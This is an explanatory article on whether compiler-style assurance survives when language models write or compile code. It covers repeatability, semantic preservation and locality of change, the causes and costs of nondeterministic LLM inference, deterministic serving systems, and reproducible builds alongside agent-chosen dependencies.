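# Software assurance when a language model writes the code: which practices survive a stochastic toolchain

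## What do compilers and build tools promise that a language model does not?

Software assurance is the work of gathering evidence that a program does what it should. Reviewers read the code, engineers run tests, and in fields such as aviation, regulators also want records of how the developers built the program and with which tools. Most of this evidence concerns source code, the text that programmers write in a language such as C or Java. A processor cannot run source code, so a compiler translates it into machine code, the numeric instructions that the processor carries out. The compiler is part of a toolchain, the set of programs that turn source code into running software. The toolchain also includes linkers, which join separately compiled pieces, and scripts that call each tool in the right order. One run of the toolchain is a build, and the file it produces is a binary.

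A specification states what the program must do, in ordinary language or in a formal language that a machine can check. A test runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with an expected one. A passing test is evidence about one binary on one input. Engineers also treat it as evidence about next week's build and the copies on customers' machines, because they assume that the toolchain will turn the same source into the same program again. A reviewer who approves source code assumes that the compiler will not change what the code does. Both assumptions have held well enough for decades that few developers think about them.

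Neither promise comes with a large language model, a system that produces text, including code, in response to a written request called a prompt. Yet according to Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing, its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Montoro (2026) pointed out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* that the filing does not define a contribution.

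Some developers conclude that hardly anyone will read source code in the future, just as hardly anyone now reads assembly language, the human-readable form of machine code. *I still care about the code* (2025), a Thoughtworks article, records that claim and argues against it. Vivek Haldar defends a version of it in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* He argues that compilers let people stop writing assembly, that models let them state their intent in plain language, and that this further step up in abstraction is the point of the comparison. The usual reply is that compilers are deterministic and models are not. *Worth Reading* (2026), an August post on the ipSpace networking blog, makes this reply and adds that compilers are now almost free of bugs. The word "deterministic" is too broad here, because it covers at least three properties, and a tool can have one and lack another.

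### Repeatability, semantic preservation and locality of change

Repeatability means that the same input gives the same output, bit for bit. Anyone can test for it by building twice and comparing the files, without knowing what the program is for.

A translation preserves semantics if every behaviour of the translated program is one that the language definition permits for the source code. The definition often permits several behaviours for the same program, and a correct compiler may pick any of them.

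This promise is narrower than programmers tend to think. D'Silva, Payer and Song describe a "correctness-security gap", in which several standard optimisations that are formally proven to preserve a program's function can still break a security guarantee in the source. The proofs model the state of the program but not the state of the machine running it. Timing is a related case. Cryptographic code has to take the same time on every input, or an attacker can work out secrets from the delays. *Can chatbots craft correct code?*, a December 2025 essay from the security company Trail of Bits, points out that most languages give programmers no way to ask for this.

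Locality of change means that a small edit to the input changes only the related behaviour of the output. A developer who rewords an error message expects the tax calculation to stay the same.

A compiler can preserve meaning without being repeatable. In *Nondeterminism's not the problem*, the software developer Isaac Vando imagines a compiler that randomly chooses which register (a storage slot inside the processor) holds each value. Two builds of the same source will almost certainly differ, but both will do what the source specifies.

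Conversely, a language model can be made to repeat its output exactly, and if it then writes a faulty program, it writes the same faulty program every time. Models normally choose each next piece of text by weighted chance. Vando ran a short script against a small Llama model with the randomness turned off, and again with a fixed seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Both settings gave the same sentence on every run shown, while the ordinary setting gave a new one each time. On many services a fixed seed is not enough to make the output repeat, a common complaint that Willison (2025) discusses.

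A tool can be repeatable without being local. In a Hacker News discussion of Vando's post, one commenter cared whether the output of a request for some firmware would change if the request lost its capital letter, not whether the same request always gave the same output. Another thought that most people who complain about determinism really mean this sensitivity to wording. A tool can also be both repeatable and local but still wrong. For example, a translator that turned every plus sign into a minus would always give the same output for the same input, and an edit to one function would not affect unrelated code.

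Semantic preservation does not fully guarantee locality either. C lets the compiler choose the order in which it evaluates a function's arguments. An unrelated edit nearby can make an optimising compiler switch that order, and if both arguments print something, the program's output changes even though both translations are correct. This is rare enough in practice, and good style avoids it, so a compiler that preserves meaning gives programmers most of the locality they need.

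Trail of Bits reports a case of lost locality from its own work, in which a request to fix one crash led to an edit that broke a tool's main function. A developer was running Vendetect, the company's tool for finding copied code, and asked Claude for help when it crashed. Claude blamed a recursive function (one that calls itself) and submitted a long rewrite that used loops instead. The crash stopped, but the tool's output was now empty and the unit tests failed. The real cause was two files whose names differed only in capitalisation, on a computer that treats such names as identical. This is one anecdote, and a person new to the code could have made the same mistake.

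### Three ways to use a model

How much any of this matters depends on what happens to the model's output.

Most teams treat a model's output as committed code. The model writes it once, and the team then stores, reviews and builds it like any other source. Nobody reruns the prompt, so the model's lack of repeatability does not affect later builds. The ordinary compiler still preserves the meaning of whatever the model wrote, though that meaning may be wrong, as it may be when a person writes the code. The property at risk is locality, which can fail each time someone asks the model for an edit. A commenter in another Hacker News (2026) thread thought this arrangement spoils the compiler analogy altogether, since the team still delivers code and usually throws the conversation away. Doing the same with a compiler would mean discarding the source and submitting the binary for review.

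Regeneration follows the compiler analogy more closely. The team keeps the specification, tests and other records, discards the implementation, and has a model produce a new one when something needs to change. Repeatability now matters, because an unchanged specification can produce a different program. Locality is at even greater risk, because a one-line change to the specification can lead the model to rewrite the whole program, and anything the specification left open may come out differently. Specifications leave a great deal open. *DSLs Enable Reliable Use of LLMs* (2026) points out that a large system involves very many small design decisions, which nobody can fully know beforehand. Once made, those decisions persist in committed code. Semantic preservation is hard even to state unless the specification is in a formal language. Later experiments on regenerated programs quantify some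 of these risks.

A language model can also act as the compiler, translating source code into the running program during the build. This puts all three properties at risk, especially semantic preservation, because the output goes straight into use and nobody expects to read it. In *The New Compiler Stack*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reviewed 159 studies of language models in compilation and sorted them by the model's role. A "translator" rewrites the program directly, and they warn that it can produce code with valid syntax but the wrong meaning. They therefore want a check after every translation, ranging from compiling the result to using automated provers, with a repair loop for whatever fails. Their translator category also includes one-off conversions between programming languages, whose output a team may well keep as committed code. A "generator" writes a program that then does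 the transforming. People can inspect and reuse that program, so it is committed code too.

The survey's remaining role, the "selector", poses the least risk to correctness because the model only chooses among transformations that compiler engineers have already built, for instance by setting the order in which the optimisation steps run. Any valid choice gives a valid translation. This is close to a real-life version of Vando's random-register compiler, in that the binary may vary from build to build but its correctness depends on the conventional compiler.

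### The dispute between Trail of Bits and Vando

A Trail of Bits essay argues that a compiler's job is to preserve meaning, so an unintended change of meaning is a compiler bug, and that this has held at every step from assembly to C to Python to Rust. A language model, by contrast, will probably give different code the next time it receives the same prompt, and even with the randomness turned off, an update to the model changes its behaviour. The essay adds that ordinary language is ambiguous, since "add error handling" might mean catching exceptions, checking inputs, returning error codes or writing to a log. Even when the input is exact source code, nothing guarantees that a model's translation is equivalent. The essay concludes that developers cannot stop reading code until they have tools that prove a model's output keeps the intended behaviour.

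Only the premise about variation concerns repeatability. Yet the essay presents determinism as the most important distinction, then says a few lines later that the difference is about semantic guarantees.

Vando, who does not mention Trail of Bits, rejects the determinism half of this case and keeps most of the rest. Vando argues that people could still rely on a compiler if it were randomised, and would still have to review a model's code if its seed were fixed, so variation cannot be the reason for the review. Vando's explanation is that "programming languages have semantics; prompts don't." The Java Language Specification takes 892 pages to define what a Java program will do, and when a program behaves otherwise, the toolchain has a fault that someone can fix. When a prompt yields an unwanted program, there is no such fault to find. Giving prompts a precise meaning would turn them into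 a programming language, and the user would be writing code again. Even then, an outside checker would be needed to ensure that the model's output matched that meaning, and Vando expects the result to be a slow and expensive compiler that sometimes fails.

One reader on Hacker News (2026) found this pedantic, because people use "deterministic" to mean that a compiler's programs behave the same way, even if its binaries vary. The reader may well be right about usage, but is then agreeing with Vando's point, because the property those people want is semantic preservation.

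The two accounts can be tested on an example that Trail of Bits supplies. The input is a C function:

```c
int increment(int n) {
    return n + 1;
}
```

The essay's author asked Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, three leading models of the time, to translate it into Python. All three gave the same answer:

```python
def increment(n: int) -> int:
    return n + 1
```

A C `int` is 32 bits on most current machines, so its largest value there is 2,147,483,647. Adding one overflows, and the C standard leaves the result undefined, so the program may produce a negative number, crash, or do anything else. Python integers have no upper limit, so the Python function returns 2,147,483,648. None of the models flagged the difference, and Trail of Bits counts it as a change of meaning.

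The translation is correct by the essay's own test, which is whether the two programs behave identically "for all valid inputs". They return the same number for every value below the largest. At the largest value, C permits any behaviour, so whatever Python does there lies within Allowed(s). The example also shows no variation, since three different models gave identical answers.

Problems could come from behavior that the source does not state. Trail of Bits suggests that the developer may have seen in the machine code that this particular compiler wraps around on overflow, and come to depend on it elsewhere. The Python version would break the code that depends on wrapping. The next release of the same C compiler might break it too, because the compiler never guaranteed wrapping.

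Trail of Bits' example would support its argument if the function used `unsigned int`. C does define overflow for that type, so the count would wrap to zero. The same Python body would then be wrong for exactly one input out of about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary set of tests could easily miss it. A C compiler with that fault would have a bug by definition. Trail of Bits did not try this version, and a good model might handle it correctly, but nobody has promised that it will. This part of the essay's argument therefore holds despite the flaw in its example.

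It also shows where Vando's slogan stops applying. The slogan fits code written or regenerated from a request in plain English, where the gap is in the input. C has a semantics, so when a model compiles C, the gap is in the tool. Nothing guarantees that the model follows the definition of C, as a machine-checked proof does, in the strongest case, for the compiler CompCert. Vando raises the resulting problem only in passing, which is how to make a model implement a semantics at all.

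Alperen Keles extends the point about plain English by imagining a model that never makes mistakes in the usual sense and always returns some reasonable implementation. A request for a note-taking app would still fit a vast number of programs, and the model would have to guess at the data model, error behaviour and security measures. Compilers also take decisions away from programmers, such as where code sits in memory, but a language definition limits what those decisions can affect. This argument should remain valid longer than the increment example, because newer models may well detect the overflow, but no improvement in a model can reveal which of several acceptable programs the user had in mind.

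Vando goes too far in calling determinism "completely irrelevant". In the forum thread *LLMs could be, but shouldn't be compilers*, about Keles's essay, one participant trusts compiler output unchecked because compilers are deterministic, and another replies that determinism is neither necessary nor sufficient for control. The second participant is right about a single output but overlooks the value of repeatability for testing. John Regehr, in *Non-deterministic Compilers?*, reports that real compilers have several times compiled a file correctly and then, given the same file, produced a program that crashed or gave wrong answers. The usual cause was a memory bug in the compiler, combined with an operating system that places programs at random addresses. Regehr worries that safety-critical code might happen to compile correctly for testing, pass, and then be compiled again. A second binary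 that differs from the first does no harm if the translator is correct, but if it is only usually correct, the second binary may contain a fault that was absent from the one tested.

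## Can a language model be made to give the same output every time?

A language model can be made to give the same output every time if the user controls both its weights (the numbers that training produced) and the machines that run it. Since September 2025, several groups have built servers that return the same output for the same prompt, bit for bit, and one now runs only 4 to 17% slower than an ordinary server. But most people rent a model from a provider, and most of the causes of variation are in the provider's systems.

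### Where the variation comes from

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each new token, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The server turns the logits into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours high-scoring tokens, and at temperature zero the server takes the top one. At any other temperature, a fixed seed makes the random numbers repeat. Either temperature zero or a fixed seed would make the output repeat if the logits were the same every time, as they evidently were in Vando's short script.

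A language model's calculations do not come out the same every time on a busy server, and the explanation starts with rounding. Computers store fractions to a limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in BF16, a 16-bit number format commonly used to run models. Just above 1, BF16 can only represent steps of 1/128, or about 0.0078. If the two small numbers are added first, they make 0.0043, and the total of 1.0043 rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 and 0.0016 are added first, the result rounds down to 1, and so does the result of then adding 0.0027. A 32-bit format gives the same total for both orders in this example, but higher precision only makes such differences smaller and rarer.

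The order of the additions changes mainly because other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* gave this explanation in September 2025. The popular explanation had been that a GPU, the type of processor that runs most models, adds numbers on many cores at once, in an order that depends on which core finishes first. But the company's researchers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical bits every time. They also point out that a language model producing text hardly ever needs the operations in which the order depends on which core finishes first.

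The batch, the group of requests that the server processes together, does vary. Kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, divide their sums among the GPU's cores differently depending on the batch's size. With few requests, a kernel may split one long sum into pieces so that every core has work, while with many it gives each core whole sums. One user's rounding errors therefore depend on how many other users there are at that moment. The server would produce the same outputs again if it received exactly the same requests from everyone, but no single user can arrange that.

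Batch size is not quite the only cause of varying output. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) repeatedly ran one prompt by itself on an Nvidia H100 GPU and still got different texts. The variation stopped when they switched off one of Nvidia's kernels for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones.

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights, at temperature zero. It got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab switched to batch-invariant kernels, which add each request's numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 completions were identical.

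A rounding error matters only when two tokens nearly tie. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another run of the same question put "have" ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single swap can change the rest of the text. A fixed seed does not prevent this, because the same random number can select a different token once the probabilities have shifted. *Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) found that probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shift the most from run to run.

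Individual outputs vary far more than average quality does. In *DETENT*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model 1,319 school maths problems at three levels of server load. The text changed on 790 of them and the final answer on 33, yet accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0%. Yuan and colleagues ran a smaller test that included programming, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. On easy problems from the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.67 percentage points in BF16 and 0.37 in 32-bit arithmetic. On a maths competition, where the model writes much longer chains of reasoning, the standard deviations were 9.15 points and zero. That competition has only 30 problems, so a few changed answers move the score a lot.

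Caching and prompt chunking regroup the sums in a similar way. A server first reads the whole prompt (prefill), then generates one token at a time (decoding). It caches intermediate results for each token to avoid recomputing them. The server may also reuse results from an earlier request that began with the same text, if they are still in memory.

Servers also cut long prompts into chunks. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* gives an example with two 6,000-token prompts and a chunk that holds 8,192 tokens. The first prompt leaves room for 2,192 tokens of the second. If the attention kernel works in blocks of 2,048 tokens, the cut falls 144 tokens into the second prompt's second block. A first prompt of a different length would move the cut. LMSYS, the group behind the open-source server SGLang, fixed this by allowing cuts only at block boundaries.

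Providers also change the model or the serving software while customers keep sending the same request. OpenAI has returned a "system fingerprint" with its responses, which identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings in use. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI updates them, so customers can at least see that something has changed.

Agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results, vary even on a perfectly repeatable server. Test logs contain times and temporary file names that change between runs. A web search returns new pages, and a command that finishes on a quiet machine may hit its time limit on a busy one. Two agents working in parallel can report back in either order. All of this goes into the next prompt, so the model no longer receives the same input. To replay an agent's run, an engineer has to record every tool result and feed it back in the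 original order. Rounding can also change what an agent does. Qi and colleagues found that changing only the batch altered the function call, and therefore the action, on 2 of 188 tool-use queries.

### What repeatability costs

The first batch-invariant kernels were slow. Thinking Machines Lab timed them on a single GPU with Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the one in the Feynman test. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short outputs. The batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, or 42 after the lab improved the attention kernel. LMSYS used the same idea in a deterministic mode for SGLang and measured an average slowdown of 34%, which it compared with 61.5% for Thinking Machines (42 seconds against 26). LMSYS still recommended the mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

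A deterministic mode also slows down users who don't need it. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports that SGLang generated 931 tokens a second when running eleven requests together. When one of them needed a repeatable answer, the whole batch had to use slower kernels, and the rate fell to 415.

Their alternative, LLM-42, generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and then checks them. Once it has a window of perhaps 32 or 64 new tokens, it runs them through the same model again in a batch of fixed shape, so the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first disagreement, uses the second run's token there, discards the rest and resumes generating. It also replaces the first run's cached results with the second run's, because the originals could carry rounding differences into later tokens. In the eleven-request test it reached 911 tokens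 a second. When every request needed repeatability, it recomputed 11% of its tokens on the worst workload.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the second pass by controlling the shape of the batch from the start. Most standard kernels give a request the same result in any position if the batch size stays the same. CoRun therefore reads each prompt alone and then generates in batches of exactly 256, filling empty places with dummy tokens. In a test with 32 requests, one decoding step took 19.4 milliseconds on standard vLLM, 88.4 in its batch-invariant mode and 32.6 with CoRun. Throughput was 15% to 324% higher than in the batch-invariant mode. Padding wastes computation when the server has few users, so CoRun suits an overnight job better than one developer waiting for an answer. With a single request, it becomes slower than the batch-invariant mode once it pads beyond 64 places.

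Detent, built by Xin and colleagues, comes closest to the speed of a standard server. They noticed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that the variation arises when the server chooses kernels, or settings for a kernel, according to the batch. Detent analyses the program that makes this choice, finds the fewest values that must be fixed to make the choice independent of the batch, and tunes those values to the expected traffic. On Llama-3.1-70B and a Qwen model across four GPUs, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per output token as a standard server, while the existing deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long.

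Those figures apply when the operator has predicted the traffic correctly. With values tuned for a different kind of workload, Detent took up to 4.17 times as long as with the right ones. Retuning can also change the outputs, so an operator who wants to replay an old request needs to keep the old values.

Xin and colleagues also compared Detent with LLM-42, which they had adapted to a newer version of SGLang. Detent's median response time was lower at every request rate they tried, even when LLM-42 had to make only 2% of requests repeatable. For offline processing of long documents, LLM-42 was slightly faster when no more than a fifth of the requests needed repeatability. Xin and colleagues developed Detent, so the comparison is not independent, but they did check their adaptation against the original LLM-42, and its speed was close.

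### Vosti: a definition and a proof

None of the production modes came with a formal statement of what the whole server must guarantee. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, supplied one in September 2026. They fix a configuration *W*, which covers the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that can affect a value. The view of a request is the list of outputs it has received, each consisting of the full set of logits and the chosen token. It omits timing, position in the batch and everything belonging to other requests. A server is deterministic if, for any two runs under the same *W* and any new request *r₁* in one and *r₂* in the other:

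```text
if    prompt(r₁) = prompt(r₂)  and  sampler₀(r₁) = sampler₀(r₂)
then  view(r₁) ≤ view(r₂)  or  view(r₂) ≤ view(r₁)
```

Here `sampler₀` is the starting state of the random draw, including any seed, and `≤` means that the second list starts with the first. The lists may differ in length because one run may have stopped earlier. The logits must match in every bit, which is stricter than requiring the same text, since a tiny change in the logits usually doesn't change the top token.

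Qin and colleagues tested vLLM and SGLang against this standard, using two small models on one GPU. They varied the other requests in the batch and the size of the prompt chunks. They also compared logits from prefill with those from generating the same text token by token, and logits computed from scratch with those computed using cached results. On Llama3.1-8B, three of the four production "deterministic" configurations matched every time. The fourth, SGLang with attention kernels written in the GPU language Triton, matched on only 3 of 384 comparisons between prefill and generation. On Gemma3-4B, all four failed in every category. The table shows how many comparisons matched in every bit for Gemma3-4B. FA3 is FlashAttention 3, a fast attention kernel.

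| Server and mode | Attention kernel | Batch | Chunking | Reading vs generating | Cached text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, batch-invariant | FA3 | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | Triton | 242 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 192 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | FA3 | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | Triton | 256 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 9 of 14 |
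| Vosti | Triton | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

Some of the failures occurred because FA3 chose its method based on the longest text in the batch, so a long request could change the arithmetic for a short one. The results may overstate how often users of the production modes would see different text, because the prompts were random tokens with lengths chosen to be awkward, and the test counts any changed bit. Xin and colleagues found both modes batch-invariant on the two models they tested, and SGLang's mode never changed the text of a maths answer. An operator should still test the exact combination of model, kernel and workload before relying on the label.

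Qin and colleagues also gave the name Vosti to the server they built to meet their definition. Their proof that it does so has two layers. The upper layer covers the engine, which schedules requests and manages the cache. This layer treats each GPU operation as an unknown function of one request's input and ignores the arithmetic inside. Using Verus, a tool that checks proofs about Rust programs, they show that every cached result equals what the server would get by computing it afresh. It follows, one step at a time, that each set of logits depends only on *W* and on that request's own text so far.

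The lower layer justifies treating a GPU operation as such a function. An analyser compares two runs of the same kernel, such as one on a full batch and one on a single request. It uses Z3, an automated theorem prover, to show that both runs apply the same operations in the same order to the numbers that affect the chosen request. If the inputs are equal, the rounding is therefore equal too. The method requires fixed kernel settings, so Vosti sets them at startup and rejects any others.

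The proof that the model server repeats its output still relies on a large trusted base that includes an ordinary compiler (Triton), the GPU, the analyser and the link between the two proofs, which neither tool checks. The attention proof also assumes that no value overflows to infinity, which Vosti does not check at run time. Vosti passed all 5,488 test comparisons on seven models of up to 31 billion parameters. It generates text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. It runs on only one GPU and does not support mixture-of-experts models, a common design for large models in which each token passes through only part of the network.

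### What repeatability is good for

Repeatable output helps most clearly with debugging. If a model writes a faulty function, an engineer can replay the request, get the same function, and change one part of the prompt at a time to find the cause. Without repeatability, a fault that disappears after a change may have disappeared by chance.

Repeatability also lets an auditor who has the weights, the configuration and the recorded prompt rerun the request and confirm that a given model produced a given file. Xin and colleagues name such checks as a use for Detent. Repeatability also means that regenerating code from an unchanged specification gives the same program, as long as nobody changes the model or the server.

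The Vosti definition requires neither correctness nor locality of change. As Qin and colleagues point out, a server that always returned zeros would satisfy it. The definition also relates only requests with identical prompts, so it doesn't limit how much the output changes when the prompt is edited.

All these systems guarantee the same output only on the same type of GPU with the same software, so a team that wants to regenerate a program in ten years would have to keep the weights, the server software, its settings and a working GPU of the right type.

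### What a provider's customers can control

Customers of the leading providers have less control over a model's output than they did. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related sampling settings as removed from the October 21, 2026 version of its programming interface, and a request that includes them now returns an error. Anthropic suggests guiding the model through the prompt instead. Setting temperature to zero never guaranteed identical output, but it removed the largest source of variation. Anthropic's newest models also adjust how much they reason before answering, and its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that customers cannot turn this off.

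OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes outputs as non-deterministic by default and offers a seed and the fingerprint for "some control" over them. The seed option may not last. A developer in the forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reported that OpenAI had marked it as deprecated in its older interface and left it out of the newer one, though this is a user's account, not an announcement. Microsoft, which also sells access to models with a seed setting, warns that outputs can differ even when both seed and fingerprint match. Cohere says that the same seed will give the same tokens in consecutive requests, but that model updates may invalidate the seed.

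Customers can usually choose a particular model version, which protects them from a switch to a new model, but the batch sizes and kernels used to run it can still change. Versions are also available for only a short time by the standards of software tools. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, fourteen months after the date in that model's full name. Claude Opus 4.5, one of the three models in the Trail of Bits translation test, is due to be retired on January 22, 2027, after which nobody will be able to repeat that part of the test through Anthropic's own interface. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of retired models and hopes to offer them again at some point, but has given no date.

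A customer who needs the same code again next year should therefore store the code rather than rely on the prompt to reproduce it. A team that needs to rerun the model can use one with public weights on its own machines. The systems above already support some large public-weight models. Zhao and colleagues tested CoRun on DeepSeek-V3 and on Qwen3-235B, the same model that produced 80 accounts of Feynman's life.

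## What do reproducible builds still prove when a model wrote the source?

A build is reproducible if anyone can repeat it from the same source, in the same environment, and get an identical binary. This proves that the binary came from that source, whether a person or a model wrote it. A team keeps all of this assurance if it stores the model's code and builds it with ordinary tools, but loses nearly all of it if it stores only the prompt, because hardly anyone outside the team can get the same program from the prompt.

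### How an independent rebuild works

The first builder records the build environment along with the binary. Debian, a Linux distribution, keeps this record in a `.buildinfo` file, which lists the exact versions of the compiler and every other package the build relied on, and a hash of each output file. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents. With a modern hash function, nobody knows how to make two different files with the same hash.

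A second party then installs the same versions on another machine, builds the same source and hashes the result. If the two hashes match, the files are identical bit for bit.

Many programs fail this comparison at first, usually for trivial reasons. The German news site heise, in *Debian 14*, names timestamps, random build identifiers and files that the tools process in varying order. The LLVM Project's *Deterministic builds with clang and lld*, a guide from the developers of a widely used compiler, explains how to remove such differences:

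- C programs can ask the compiler to insert the date and time of compilation, and Microsoft's linker writes the current time into every program. A linker option replaces that time with a hash of the program, although part of Windows 7 still reads the field as a date and gets confused.
- Binaries often contain the name of the folder where the developer kept the source, mainly to help debuggers. Relative paths solve this, but some debuggers then need extra settings to find the source.
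- A tool that writes its results in whatever order its parallel threads finish will give a different file each time, so its developers have to impose a fixed order.

The guide's degrees of reproducibility range from two builds matching in the same folder on the same machine to anyone getting the same bits on any machine by following the instructions. To check a stranger's binary, a rebuilder needs either the strongest degree or, as in Debian, a faithful copy of the original build environment.

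### What a match proves

A matching rebuild proves that the recorded tools turn this source into this binary. An attacker who breaks into the build server and alters its output has to make the same alteration on every rebuilder's machine, or the hashes will differ. The SolarWinds attackers faced no such check when their malware, SUNSPOT, added a back door to the company's network-management software during the build. David A. Wheeler's *Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* recommends independently verified reproducible builds against this kind of attack.

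A match does not show that the source is correct or safe. A program with a wrong tax formula, or with a back door in plain view, will rebuild to the same bits every time. A match also does not show that the compiler translated the source correctly, because both parties used the same compiler and would have gotten the same mistranslation.

Reproducible builds are useful mainly because they let people review source code instead of machine code. A matching rebuild ties the binary to the source, and the reviewer's conclusions about the source also apply to the binary because the compiler preserves the program's meaning. If the compiler didn't, a reviewer could learn very little from a match about what the program does.

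### Debian's rule

On May 10, 2026, Debian's *bits from the release team* announced that the distribution "must ship reproducible packages". New Debian packages normally pass through an area called testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. Since May 9, Debian's software has blocked a new package from testing if the rebuilders cannot reproduce it. It also blocks an update that makes a previously reproducible package irreproducible. Neither rule blocks an old package that has never been reproducible.

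By the time Debian introduced the rule, most packages already met it. Borisov reported that month in *Debian Now Blocks Non-Reproducible Packages from Testing* that rebuilders had reproduced over 98% of builds on every processor architecture, and that Debian's dashboard showed 23,728 good packages. The next stable release, Debian 14, should arrive in mid-2027, but Levsen (2026), in *bits from the release team (Debian)*, expected Debian to need a few more years to publish a release with all 42,000 or so source packages reproducible on all eight architectures.

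Gevers (2026), who signed the announcement, wrote in a follow-up that maintainers who want an exception should file a bug report explaining why they cannot fix the problem, and hoped that the number of exceptions would fall over time. Gevers also distinguished two tests that people often confuse. One Debian service tests whether a package can be reproduced under difficult conditions. The service behind the new rule uses the `.buildinfo` record to try to rebuild the exact files that Debian distributes. Gevers considers this second test, which some people call easy, the one that matters to users, because they want to know about the binaries they run.

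### Committed code and the packages it brings along

When the model's code is committed, reproducible builds still let anyone check that a binary came from the stored source, just as they do for code a person wrote. This guarantee doesn't cover the step from the prompt to the source, but it never covered the step from a programmer's intentions to the source, or required that step to be repeatable.

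But a model also chooses part of the build environment, because most programs rely on packages that other people wrote. The program's manifest, a file that the package manager reads, lists these packages. Vangala and Malik (2026), in *Code That Works, Environments That Don't*, studied how stable those lists are. They gave 50 programming tasks to three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist) in each of four languages. They prompted the agents for a complete project that would run on a clean machine, with every dependency fixed to an exact version. If a project failed to run, the agent was shown the error and could try again up to ten times.

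The agents nearly always succeeded in the end, but with very different packages. Vangala and Malik measured agreement between two package lists as the number of packages in both divided by the number in either. The lowest agreement was 7%, between Codex and Gemini on the JavaScript tasks. Even in Python, where agreement was highest, no pair of agents reached 50%. In 63% of the JavaScript comparisons and 36% of the Python ones, the two lists shared no packages.

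A single agent was no steadier on the JavaScript tasks. Vangala and Malik ran Claude three times on every task, in a fresh conversation each time. By the same measure, its package lists agreed by 7% on average in JavaScript and by 14% in Java, its most consistent language. It never gave the same list all three times in the 183 cases they could compare. Across three attempts at a task, it named between five and six packages on average, and at most 0.2 packages appeared in all three.

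These lists are short, so one different choice changes the percentage a lot, and two programs can use different libraries and both be correct. But the comparison ignored version numbers, so lists that counted as identical could still have led to different code. The most worrying finding for a reviewer is that many of the packages were unnecessary, since each one adds code that somebody has to trust. On tasks that the language's standard library could handle, Claude added at least one outside package about 92% of the time.

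The agent's first manifests were also incomplete, omitting around 62% of the packages that the JavaScript programs loaded when they ran. Vangala and Malik warn that security scans will miss such code. A scan that reads only the manifest will miss it, but most of these packages are ones that other packages require, and JavaScript's package manager can write a lock file that records them all with exact versions, which a reproducible build needs anyway.

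Building in a clean environment also exposes undeclared system libraries. Claude's C++ projects failed on the first attempt in 32 of 50 tasks, and in 28 of those Claude had assumed that a system library was already installed. It repaired all 28 after seeing the error. On a developer's own computer, with many libraries already installed, the same projects might have built, and the omissions would have surfaced later on someone else's.

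Once the team commits the code, manifest and lock file, the model's choice of packages is fixed, and the team can review it once. If the team instead regenerates the code for each version, the model may choose different packages each time, so a review of last month's packages provides little assurance about this month's.

### What a record of a model's run would need

To extend the guarantee back to the prompt, an outsider would have to rerun the model and get the same source code. The table lists what the record of such a run would have to contain. It applies both to regeneration and to a model used as the compiler, although a compiling model may use fewer tools.

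| Part of the record | Why the output depends on it | What usually stops an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | They determine the score of every possible token | Most leading providers keep them secret |
| Server software, its settings and the type of GPU | They determine how the sums are rounded | Providers rarely disclose them and change them without notice |
| The full context, including hidden instructions and any files the model read | The model reads all of it before writing | It often includes private code and instructions that the product adds |
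| Sampler state, meaning the temperature and seed | It determines each random choice | Some providers no longer let customers set it |
| Every tool result, in order | Each result becomes part of the next prompt | Web pages, clocks and test logs have changed since |
| The user's replies and corrections | They steer the rest of the session | Teams seldom save them |

An agent's session involves far more than one prompt. *Preferred form of modification* (excors, 2026), a comment on the Linux news site LWN, describes coding assistants as several model sessions that write prompts for one another, mixed with web searches, file access and user input in a feedback loop. Another reader objected that a seed reproduces a model's output only on the same software and hardware, and excors replied that any reproducible build has such conditions. The reply is fair for a model with public weights, but not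 for a rented one, because the rebuilder cannot copy its software.

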